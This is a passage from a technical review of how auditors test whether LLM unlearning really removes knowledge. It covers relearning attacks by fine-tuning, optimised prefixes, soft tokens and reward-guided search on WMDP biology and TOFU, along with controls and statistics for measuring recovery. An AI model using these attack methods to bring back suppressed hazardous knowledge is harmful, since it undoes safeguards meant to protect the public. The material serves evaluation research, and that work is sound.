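They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the attack and the scoring, so to succeed a method had to remove facts, not just one way of stating them. They also limited the unlearning strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

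The recovery of at least 88% reported earlier applies to the three sets from the original training and is relative to the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, the attack still restored high accuracy on the years, so the need to protect retained knowledge was not what limited the unlearning methods.

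On the random birthdays, recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. One of those two raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on retained text, and the other trains on wrong answers. Guessing gives at least 25% on this measure, so the attack recovered little after either method. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. If so, tests that first teach a model invented facts will make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

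A low score after the attack is informative only if the attack can find hidden knowledge, so Deeb and Roger tested it on a model they knew still contained the knowledge. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays of the same kind was still 82%. The unlearned facts had to remain in the frozen first half, and the attack raised accuracy on them to 83%.

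This was a hard case, because the unlearning had to hide some people's birthdays while leaving others accessible. But it was artificial, and it took many attempts to make the unlearning work. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, since exposing one fact would not expose the rest. The design also does not suit skills such as programming, because training on some tasks improves performance on others.

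### Leaks between supposedly separate facts

The design depends on T teaching nothing that helps with V. Feng and colleagues found that a similar assumption can fail. They used Phi-1.5 as the never-trained model because it was released before TOFU was written. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions, its scores rose on questions about other invented authors.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. The model may have learned how correct options tend to differ from wrong ones, or which details usually go together in an invented biography. It may also have become better at answering with a letter. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but each would raise an unlearned model's score even if none of the knowledge remained.

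The way an auditor divides the questions can add another leak. The test has ten questions for each of 200 authors. If the auditor picked 500 of the 2,000 questions at random for training, only about 6% of the authors would have no questions in the training set (own calculation). Dividing the questions by author avoids this leak.

Deeb and Roger also had a leak in an early version of their birthday data. It accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birthdays, and their attack recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods that now score below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same attack, which is close to guessing.

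That control covers only the birthdays. No never-trained version of Llama 3 exists for the years, MMLU or WMDP, so some of the recovery there may be fresh learning. Leakage would have to be very large to explain all of it. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model scored 63% after the attack (invented numbers), fresh learning would have to lift a never-trained model from about 25% to 63%. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice texts, its score on the robust WMDP questions rose by only about 2 points. So leakage is more likely to cause a false positive when the excess is small than to produce the large recoveries that Deeb and Roger report.

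### Recovery from text without the answer

A model is much less likely to succeed by chance when it has to write an unusual name than when it has to pick one of four options. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with TOFU. One invented author wrote two books, *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model completed a sentence about his famous books with "Tensor Law". Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only the first book, and it wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again. They state that the training text alone was not enough to infer the missing titles.

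Across many such tests, the attack found the missing words more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often after more unlearning. How easily an attack brings back fine-tuned facts depends on how far the unlearning went, which may partly explain the contrast with Deeb and Roger's birthdays. More attack steps did not always help. On TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps, so an auditor who looked only at the end of a long attack could miss an earlier peak.

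A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that such recovery is relearning. They trained a language model to reproduce lists of common first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared up to seven times. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and did not contain "Mark". They then gave the model 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair.

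| Attack steps | Pair appeared once in the original lists | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Success depended strongly on how often the pair appeared in the original lists, which should not have happened if the attack text had taught the model to write "Mark". The model that had seen the pair only once is close to a never-trained control. It had no successes in 100 attempts, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3% (own calculation). The 100% success rate for a pair that appeared seven times must therefore be almost entirely due to relearning.

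Even fine-tuning on unrelated text sometimes brought the pair back, 20% of the time with lists of women's names and 9% of the time with gibberish. The model could not have learned from either that "Mark" follows "Anthony".

### Shared wording as a trigger

Hu and colleagues concluded that attack text works better when its content is related to the forgotten knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar wording matters more. They reanalysed a benchmark in which text on related topics had seemed to revive more knowledge than unrelated text. Some of the related texts were longer, so the models trained on them for more steps. When all models trained for the same number of steps and were compared by their best scores, most of the related texts' advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler did about as well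 as text about the books.

Yoon and colleagues then removed ten TOFU authors from a model and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a description such as place and date of birth. They compared two attack texts:

- Questions about other facts from the same authors' lives, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"
- Questions that asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about different authors.

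The test questions were about twice as similar in wording to the name questions as to the biographical ones, with similarity scores of 0.45 and 0.23. The score is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other and L is the length of the longer sentence.

Fine-tuning on the name questions consistently revived more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on the biographical questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the name questions brought names back within a few updates, while the biographical questions revived none. This is strong evidence of relearning. The biographical questions contained the names that the model had to produce, so they should have worked better if the model were learning the names afresh. The name questions contained only other authors' names, and a never-trained model could hardly have inferred "Basil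 Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from them. However, the success rates are imprecise because there were only ten authors.

The explanation seems to lie in which words the model unlearned. Answers about names all began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the model's error on these repeated words more than on the names. Fine-tuning on questions with the same wording quickly restored the opening words, and then the names. When they paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the two errors stayed closer together. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the same attack recovered nothing.

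This makes the comparison with a never-trained model more important for an auditor. Fine-tuning on text in the same format as the test is often the most effective way to recover suppressed knowledge, but Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can also raise a never-trained model's score on multiple-choice questions. Choosing text on a different subject does not solve this problem if the format stays the same, and changing the format may leave suppressed knowledge undetected.

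### Damage that passes for removal

Excess recovery assumes that the unlearned and never-trained models are equally able to learn. Unlearning can break this assumption by damaging the model. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, give an example from image generation. They trained models on handwritten digits, removed the digit 1 and then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps on 20 images of it. They gave a never-trained model the same attack, generated 128 images from each model and counted how many a classifier recognised as a 1. Their measure is the ratio of the two changes:

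|change in the unlearned model's share| ÷ |change in the never-trained model's share|

Unlearning by gradient ascent left the model unable to draw digits, so it could not relearn to draw a 1. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 20.7 to 612.3. The ratio was therefore zero, but this is not evidence of perfect removal.

The less destructive methods are harder to interpret. UNO kept image quality close to the original, at 21.8, and had a ratio of 0.27. The published ratios fit an increase of 30 images out of 128 for UNO and 111 for the never-trained model (own inference). An auditor without the never-trained model for comparison might have taken those 30 images as recovery, but Mandal and Gottwald take the result as a sign that the model had really forgotten the digit. However, removal alone should make the model learn about as fast as the never-trained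 one. The unlearned model learned much more slowly, so something else about it was holding it back, and that could also have concealed remaining knowledge.

Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. Three crude pruning methods each left a TOFU model with an extraction strength of 0.033 before and after the attack, below the never-trained model's 0.059. The attack recovered nothing, but the models' usefulness on other tasks had fallen to zero. Their own pruning method resisted attack better than RMU and NPO and avoided this collapse, but its usefulness was still only 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the never-trained model, so damage may account for some of its resistance.

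A weak attack can also make it look as if the knowledge was removed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attacker's usual optimiser with a simpler one, the RMU model stayed at 0.035, although another setting had raised it to 0.611. They treat a setting as uninformative if no unlearned model gains at least 0.10 under it.

An auditor can check whether unlearning damaged a model's general ability to learn by teaching newly invented facts to both the unlearned model and the never-trained model during the attack. Suppose the never-trained model answers 80% of the questions about these facts and the unlearned model only 45% (illustrative numbers). Low excess recovery on the forget set would then be poor evidence of removal. If both models answer about 80%, general damage is a less likely explanation for low excess recovery. A method that slows learning only on the forbidden subject could still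 pass this check, so the new facts should come from a closely related subject.

A longer search over fine-tuning settings can also overcome slow learning. Deeb and Roger attacked a model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the model reached about the same accuracy as the original model did with fine-tuning.

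### Related knowledge that passes for retention

The opposite error occurs when the unlearned model learns faster for a reason other than remaining knowledge of the forget set. Mandal and Gottwald repeated their attack on models of face photographs that had unlearned the men. All four unlearning methods gave ratios above 1, from 1.33 to 1.53, and Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models still encoded the forgotten faces. For UNO, the ratio is consistent with an increase of 95 images out of 128, compared with 70 for the never-trained model. If both started near zero, the excess recovery was about 20 points (own calculation), which the random choice of 128 images would not easily explain.

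But the never-trained model had also seen far fewer faces. Men made up 43% of the held-out photographs. If the training photographs had a similar mix, the never-trained model learned from little more than half as many images as the original. It may therefore have been worse at drawing faces in general, and slower to learn new ones. Whether the unlearned model's better general skill counts as recovery depends on the developer's aim. It would be a failure if the developer had promised to remove all influence of the photographs, but might not be if the aim was only to remove the ability to draw men. Each ratio also comes from a single run, so the difference could partly reflect variation between attacks.

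The same problem arises with hazardous biology when the comparison model was trained on filtered data. The filter may have removed some ordinary virology along with the dangerous material. An unlearned model that kept the ordinary virology could learn more from a new article than the comparison model and answer more questions afterwards, even if it had lost every dangerous fact.

Hu and colleagues' test on WMDP shows how repaired damage and related knowledge can both inflate a recovery score. They fine-tuned unlearned models on general articles that did not directly answer the test questions, and GPT-4 scored the written answers from 1 to 10. In one comparison the original model scored 5.92, the unlearned model 1.67 and the attacked model 5.2. Unlearned models in these tests often wrote fragments that hardly formed sentences, so part of the rise probably came from restored fluency. A fluent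 model never trained on the hazardous material might also have scored well above 1.67 after fine-tuning on the same articles. The gain of 3.5 points therefore probably overstates how much hazardous knowledge came back.

When the facts are invented, an auditor can address both objections by comparing the forgotten facts with similar ones kept out of training, as described earlier. Suppose the developer writes 200 facts and randomly chooses 100 to teach and later unlearn. If the attack trains on neither group, general damage, fluency, practice with the format and related knowledge should affect both groups alike, and only the forgotten facts can benefit from what remains in the weights. If, for example, the model answers 46 of the forgotten facts and 31 of the unused ones correctly, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The comparison can still miss knowledge if unlearning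 has taught the model to avoid the forgotten facts in particular, since that would lower only their scores.

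## Prompts that may supply the answer themselves

An answer brought out by a prompt attack may come from the prompt rather than the model's weights, even though the attack leaves the weights unchanged. If a model repeats a sentence from its prompt, for example, that doesn't show it knew what the sentence says. The prompt can also supply the answer less visibly when a computer search that uses the correct answers writes it, because the search may produce a string of odd-looking tokens that steers the model towards those answers.

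### Counting the bits in a prefix

Feng and colleagues raise this objection to the prefix that Łucki and colleagues used to lift an RMU model from 29.9% to 53.9% on WMDP-Bio. They compare the information needed for such a score with the information the prefix could hold. Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, and each token of the prefix is one of about 32,000:

needed: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
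available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix is long enough to contain the answers, so Feng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the prefix revived old knowledge or introduced new knowledge.

The first figure is too high, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right without help. If a model has no knowledge of its own, information theory sets the minimum for reaching accuracy a at

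bits per question = 2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) ÷ 3)

For 55% on 1,300 questions this comes to about 380 bits, or 26 tokens (own calculation). The prefix had room to spare.

However, capacity only limits how much a prefix can hold, and its actual content depends on the information available to the search. Łucki and colleagues fitted their prefix to six test questions that the original model got right and the unlearned model got wrong. The six correct letters contain 12 bits in total and provide little information about the other 1,267 answers. Even if the attacked model got all six right, excluding those questions would lower its score only to 53.7% (own calculation).

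The other answers could have entered the prefix through the original model, which guided the search in two ways. It generated the text that the prefix was supposed to produce, and the search favoured prefixes that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. But this guidance concerned only the few questions used in the search, so it might have introduced some related facts but probably not hundreds of unrelated ones. The unlearned model would also have had to find the right part of the prefix for each question, which it had not been trained to do.

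A simpler explanation is that the prefix kept RMU's noise from starting, as Łucki and colleagues designed it to do. Orthogonalisation, which adds nothing to the prompt, recovered at least as much knowledge. The bit count shows that the prefix's length can't rule out injected answers, but it isn't evidence that the prefix contained them.

### A prefix from an overfitted model

Feng and colleagues support their objection with an experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test itself until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this overfitted model. When they put the prefix in front of every question, the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had never trained on the test, rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set.

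The rise amounts to about 177 questions, and injected answers are only one possible explanation. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so it may have contained more biology knowledge than its 39.9% score reflected, and the prefix may have helped draw that knowledge out. Or the prefix may have pushed the model towards the cues in the answer options. Larger models scored above 50% using those cues alone, so the cues could account for most of the rise. Because the search used only seven questions, both explanations seem more likely than a prefix that stored 177 separate answers.

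Two further runs could distinguish between the explanations. The first would use the same seven questions to produce a prefix on the ordinary model. If accuracy rose just as much, the overfitting would have contributed nothing. The second would train the overfitted model on a randomly shuffled answer key. The resulting prefix would pull the ordinary model towards the shuffled answers if it carried answers, but not if it only helped the model use the biology it already knows.

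In the experiment, a prefix raised the score by 14 points on a model that had not undergone unlearning. Whatever the explanation, an auditor can't treat every such rise as the return of suppressed knowledge.

### Soft tokens can produce almost any text

A language model turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers before processing it. In a stronger attack, someone with access to the weights trains such a vector directly instead of choosing tokens from the vocabulary. Researchers call the trained vector a soft token.

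Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this attack can distinguish unlearned models from others. (This is not the group behind *Distance Is Not Enough*.) They added soft tokens to questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained the tokens to make the model produce the known answer. After each failure they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. If unlearning had removed the answers, the unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than the original model.

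| Average number of soft tokens needed | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Original model | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Seven unlearned models | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The attack drew the answers from the never-trained models about as easily as from the others. With 10,000 training steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were always enough.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models (lowest p-value 0.509), but this is weak evidence that the models are alike. For the pair with the lowest p-value, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 fewer soft tokens to 1.8 more (own calculation from the published figures), so a sizeable difference remains possible.

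Their second experiment is more decisive. They generated random strings of characters, which no model could have seen in training, and trained soft tokens to make the model produce them without any other prompt. A single soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. They had to restart some failed attempts with another seed, but never more than ten times for one string. With 94 possible characters, a 150-character string contains about 980 bits of information and a 400-character string about 2,600 (own calculation), all of which must have come from the soft tokens.

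Work on text compression gives even larger figures. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained single input vectors from which an unchanged language model could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes this capacity to how easily an input can steer a model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one), rather than to a dense summary of the text's meaning.

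The result is less surprising if the attack is seen as a form of training. Prompt tuning, an established alternative to fine-tuning, keeps a model's weights fixed and trains only a few input vectors, usually on many examples. A soft-token attack does the same, but on a single example whose answer is the one the auditor hopes to recover.

When an attacker fits soft tokens to a known answer and the model then produces that answer, the success is not evidence that the answer was in the weights. Chen and colleagues also could not determine from the soft tokens where the answer came from. They trained a classifier to distinguish tokens fitted to never-trained models from tokens fitted to original models, but it gave no clear result for tokens fitted to unlearned models. Their conclusion in the published version of the paper is milder than its title. They write that such attacks "must be used carefully".

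### Keeping the answers out of the search

As with fine-tuning, the auditor can fit one prompt, or one set of soft tokens, to part of the forget set and score it on held-out facts. A guide model must not supply those facts either. The auditor can ensure this by fine-tuning a copy of the unlearned model on unrelated text and using the copy as the guide, because any information the copy contains about the held-out facts was already in the unlearned weights.

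Another safeguard is to search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply cooperatively, without specifying the answer. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a version of Llama 2 that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. The attacks drew out 50% of the correct responses, compared with 57% from the original model. These prompts had no answers to pass on, but a model never trained on Harry Potter would still be needed to show how many responses could be guessed.

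Feng and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add, though they acknowledge that counting bits is a rough measure. A limit on prompt length alone would have to be extremely tight. Suppose a model retains none of the tested knowledge, and each of the 32,000 possible one-token prompts produces a new set of random answers to all 1,273 questions. The best of these prompts would score about 30% by chance (own calculation), so an attacker who chose it by its test score would gain 5 points over the 25% expected from guessing.

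In that example, the information enters through the score. The same can happen in any search that uses a reward computed from the true answers, even if the attacker never sees them. On a four-choice question, three replies of "wrong" reveal the right option. A total score on 1,273 questions can convey up to about 10 bits per request, so a thousand requests could convey up to about 10,000 bits (own calculation).

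*REBEL* (2026) describes a search of this kind. The attacker can't see the model's weights and only rewrites the questions, for instance as role play. But the search favours rewrites with a high leakage score, which measures how much of the true answer appears in the model's reply. A rewrite may succeed because it reaches suppressed knowledge, or because repeated scoring has led the search to a question that hints at the answer.

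When an attack changes the model's weights, the reward used in training may also supply the answer. In a small 2026 project, the experimenter trained an unlearned model with a reward for overlap between its answers and the true ones. The share of forgotten questions it answered correctly on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 60%. Before training, at least one of 16 attempts was correct for about 30% of the questions, so the model could already produce some of the answers. It may have produced the others too rarely to appear in 16 attempts, or the reward may have taught them. Testing the model on questions that never earned a reward would help distinguish these explanations.

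Testing on held-out facts does not remove the effects of cues in the answer options or practice with the format. To account for these, the auditor needs to run the same search on a never-trained model and calculate excess recovery, as with fine-tuning. The search should start from scratch on that model, because a prefix fitted to the unlearned model may fail there for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In the soft-token experiment on TOFU, the never-trained model also produces every answer, so excess recovery is zero.

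### Answers longer than their prompts

Sometimes an auditor has only one text to test, such as a copyrighted passage, and can't hold anything out. Schwarzschild and colleagues propose comparing the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly:

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt

They count the text as memorised if the ratio exceeds 1. They reason that a prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all of it, so the rest must come from the weights. Their search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens, then tries one token fewer after a success and five more after a failure. The search may miss the shortest prompt, in which case the true ratio is higher than the reported one.

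For random text, the argument is exact. Suppose a developer plants a secret of 12 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, and an attacker finds an 8-token prompt that produces it. There are about 32,000⁸ prompts of up to that length, and each produces only one output. If the model had no information about the secret, the probability that any of them would work is at most

32,000⁸ ÷ 32,000¹² ≈ 1 in 10¹⁸

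(own calculation). This holds even if the attacker knew the secret and tried every possible prompt.

Ordinary text is more predictable, so a ratio above 1 is weaker evidence of memorisation. For illustration, if a model that never saw the text needs only 3 bits per token to specify a 30-token sentence, the whole sentence takes 90 bits. Six prompt tokens could supply that much, so a ratio of 5 would be possible in principle without memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in their experiments, but they allow for others, including one based on how well a language model that never saw the text can compress it.

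In practice, their search fell far short of what is possible in theory. It never found a prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random strings, or for news sentences published after the models' training. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, it found shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations. But *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) later obtained ratios above 1 for text outside the training data, after changing the released code. Whether a threshold is safe may therefore depend on the search program.

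The ratio can detect memorised text that simpler tests miss. Schwarzschild and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of TOFU from a small model. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but a considerable share still had ratios above 1.

On WMDP-Bio, Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to each question and found a median ratio of 2.50 for the original model, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. They regard a positive result from such a test as strong evidence that the information is present, and a negative one as inconclusive. But the question itself narrows down the answer, and a two-token addition has about a billion possible values, so the addition could be enough to pick out one plausible answer among many. A ratio of 1.25 would be convincing only if a never-trained model stayed clearly below it on the same questions with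 the same search.

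## Measuring partial recovery

Attacks often bring back only part of what a model lost. In the small 2026 project on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B mentioned earlier, the original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio, and unlearning with RMU lowered this to 28.0%. After the experimenter removed a direction from the model's activations, the score rose to 53.9%. The attack recovered 74%, 60%, 57% or 42% of the knowledge, depending on the formula used to measure recovery.

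### Four ratios with different zero points

All four figures come from the same expression:

recovered share = (U₁ − z) ÷ (O − z)

U₁ is the unlearned model's score after the attack, O is the original model's score, and z is the score that counts as no recovery. The measures differ mainly in their choice of z.

| Measure | Zero point z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0% | 74% |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 25%, the guessing rate | 60% |
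| Gap fraction | 28.0%, the unlearned model's score before the attack | 57% |
| Ratio with a never-trained zero | 40%, an assumed score for a never-trained model after the attack | 42% |

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides by the original model's accuracy after the same attack, so the 74% figure holds only if the original model would score 73.2% after the attack. Because z is zero, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 73.2, or 34%, and the rate would reach zero only if the model got every answer wrong.

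The reported recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from the original training therefore overstates the share of knowledge that came back. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a chance-corrected ratio of 81% if the original model scored 70%, or 76% if it scored 50% (own calculation).

Attacking the original model too is a sound precaution. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that had unlearned hazardous biology by gradient ascent and scored it on held-out questions. Its score rose from 29.0% to 69.0%, above the original model's 64.0% before any attack. This gives a gap fraction of 114%, but a share of lost knowledge can't exceed 100%. The original model would probably have gained from the same training, so its score after the attack would have been better to use in the denominator.

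The gap fraction measures how much of the unlearning's effect the attack reversed. It can be low because the unlearning had little effect. In the Llama-3-8B project, the IDK-AP method left the model at 34.9%, and the attack raised it to 42.1%. The gap fraction is only 19%, but the chance-corrected ratio is 35% because it also includes knowledge that the model never lost.

The most direct measure of how much of the forgotten knowledge the attacked model has uses a never-trained model's score as the zero. This share is the excess recovery from the earlier discussion of fine-tuning, divided by the original model's excess over the never-trained model. If no never-trained model is available, an auditor can report the share for several plausible zeros. In the example, the share falls to 29% if the zero is 46%, the score from always picking the longest answer (own calculation).

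### Correcting for guesses

The chance-corrected ratio rests on a simple model of test-taking. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with probability c of being right. Its expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)c, so

k = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

On four-choice questions, a score of 30% corresponds to knowing about 7% of the answers, after correcting for guessing. In the example, the corrected score was about 39% for the model after the attack and about 64% for the original model. Dividing the first by the second gives the 60% in the table.

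The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will score 50%, so its estimated share of known answers, k, will be one third, although it is sure of none. A model that scores below chance gets a negative k, which is impossible for a share.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, avoid test scores altogether. They look at the activations that a text produces in the original and unlearned models, and measure how much these reveal about whether the text belonged to the forget set. The information in the original model's activations splits into two parts:

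information in the original = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is the knowledge that the original and unlearned models share. Goel and colleagues estimate it by training a simple classifier on each model's activations while pushing the two classifiers to make the same predictions. As an invented example, if the original model's activations held 0.8 bits and 0.6 were shared, 75% of the knowledge would remain.

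This measure has a natural zero, but it measures membership in the forget set rather than knowledge of the facts. Texts in the forget set may also differ from other texts in subject or style, so a large residual is convincing only if a model never trained on the forget set has a smaller one.

### Intervals for a ratio

Each score in a recovery rate has its own chance error. Deeb and Roger average two runs of 157 questions and calculate that each accuracy is uncertain by at most about ±5.5 points. If the unlearned model scored 63% after the attack and the original scored 70% (invented scores), the recovery rate would be 90%. Its 95% interval would run from 80% to 101% (own calculation, treating the scores as independent), so the data would be consistent with complete recovery.

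An auditor can calculate an interval for any of the ratios with a bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Calculate every model's score on this new set, and then the ratio.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Using the same questions for every model lets part of the error cancel out. The bootstrap accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. To include variation between attack runs, the auditor has to repeat the attack and resample the runs as well.

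Fieller's method uses a formula instead. For the gap fraction, let A = U₁ − U₀ be the rise after the attack and B = O − U₀ the original gap, where U₀ is the unlearned model's score before the attack. The interval contains every share r for which

(A − rB)² ≤ 1.96² × (V_A − 2r × V_AB + r² × V_B)

V_A and V_B are the variances of A and B, and V_AB is their covariance, which matters because U₀ appears in both.

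In the RMU example, A is 25.9 points and B is 45.2. With 1,273 questions, the interval for the gap fraction is 50% to 65% (own calculation, again treating the three scores as independent).

The interval is much wider when unlearning has removed little. In one experiment in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a preference-training method called DPO lowered a model's score on WMDP-Bio from 69.8% to 64.1%, and a short fine-tuning attack returned it to 69.8%. An error of two points is about a third of this 5.7-point gap, though it would hardly matter in a gap of 45 points. The gap fraction is 100%, but the interval runs from 45% to 221%. It would still run from 61% to 163% if the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5 (own calculation).

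If the original gap is so small that it could be zero, Fieller's interval has no upper limit or covers every possible value. A bootstrap still gives two finite limits, but they mean little because some resampled gaps are close to zero or negative. The auditor should then report the scores without the ratio.

### A little of everything or all of a little

Two models can have the same average accuracy but very different knowledge. Suppose an auditor tests two models on 100 facts, asking a four-option question about each fact many times. On every question, model A chooses the correct answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time. Model B always answers correctly on 20 facts and guesses at random on the other 80. Both average 40%, and the guessing correction gives an estimate that each model knows 20% of the answers, which is true only of model B.

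Model A may be more dangerous than model B. An attacker who asks it each question 100 times and takes the most common answer will be correct about 99% of the time (own calculation, assuming independent attempts). The same method gets only the 20 known facts from model B, plus some lucky guesses that the attacker cannot distinguish from wrong ones.

The scoring rule also affects how the two kinds of knowledge appear. Xiao and colleagues score each question by the probability that the model gives to the correct option, then average these probabilities. This detects changes too small to alter the model's top choice. Model A scores 40% on this scale, but it would score 100% if the auditor counted only whether the correct option was the most probable one.

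An auditor can test each fact separately to find out which ones a model has. By the test from the quiz example, 9 correct answers in 20 independent attempts at a four-choice question would count as knowledge of the fact. But when the auditor applies this test to 100 facts, about four will pass by luck even if the model has none of them.

The false-discovery rate is the average share of false findings among all the facts that the auditor reports as recovered. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level q when the tests are independent. The auditor sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

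i-th smallest p-value ≤ i × q ÷ n

and reports the first i facts as recovered.

With q at 5% and 20 attempts per fact, this procedure finds all 20 known facts in model B and occasionally adds a false one. In model A it usually finds fewer than 20 facts, although the model has some knowledge of all 100. With 100 attempts per fact, it would find more than 90 (own calculation). The average score is the better test for weak knowledge spread across many facts, since an average of 40% over 2,000 attempts is far above chance.

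Average accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has recovered a single critical fact. If a model knows the answer to one of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is only 0.06 percentage points above chance, even if that answer is the step most people fail to work out. An audit would not detect so small a difference, but a separate test of that fact could. Even with 1,273 such tests, eight correct answers in eight attempts would be enough for the false-discovery procedure to report it (own calculation).

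This calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent guess, but a model that consistently picks the longest option will be right every time if that option is correct. The auditor therefore needs results on the same fact from models that were never trained on it, and would need a very large number of such models to get a convincing result for one fact among 1,273.

Planted secrets avoid the problem because each one has an exact p-value. If a developer plants 100 codes, each drawn from 10,000 alternatives, a single leaked code counts as a finding when it ranks among the top five (own calculation).

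### General repair

The target score may rise because an attack repairs the model's general abilities. In the Llama-3-8B project, the experimenter also fine-tuned six unlearned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no hazardous biology, and used MMLU to measure general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before and after | MMLU before and after | Target-specific recovery |
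|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% | 44.7 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% | 29.7 |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% | 24.3 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% | 14.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% | 11.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% | −2.1 |

The last column, in percentage points, is our own calculation:

target-specific recovery = rise on the target subject − rise on a control subject

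GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained text, had reduced its model to chance level on both hazardous biology and general knowledge. Fine-tuning raised both scores by almost 30 points, so the recovery was not specific to hazardous biology. The RMU model had kept its general knowledge, and fine-tuning raised only its hazardous biology score.

A model may still have had the knowledge even if the value is near zero. A broken model has to regain the ability to answer questions before it can show what it knows, and mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught GradDiff's model any virology. Its 54.1% may reflect biology knowledge it had kept, or a restored ability to use cues in the answer options. Testing a never-trained model that was damaged in the same way and then fine-tuned would help distinguish these explanations.

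A fall on the control subject can also inflate the difference used to measure recovery. More than half of IDK-AP's 11.4-point difference comes from its drop on MMLU rather than its gain on biology. Readers can see this if both changes are reported beside the difference.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that gradient ascent cut Zephyr-7B's general score from 60.4% to 26.3%, and that a relearning attack then raised its average score on the two target subjects by 16.5 points. Because the general score had fallen so far, this rise may be another case of general repair, and it cannot show on its own that hazardous knowledge came back.

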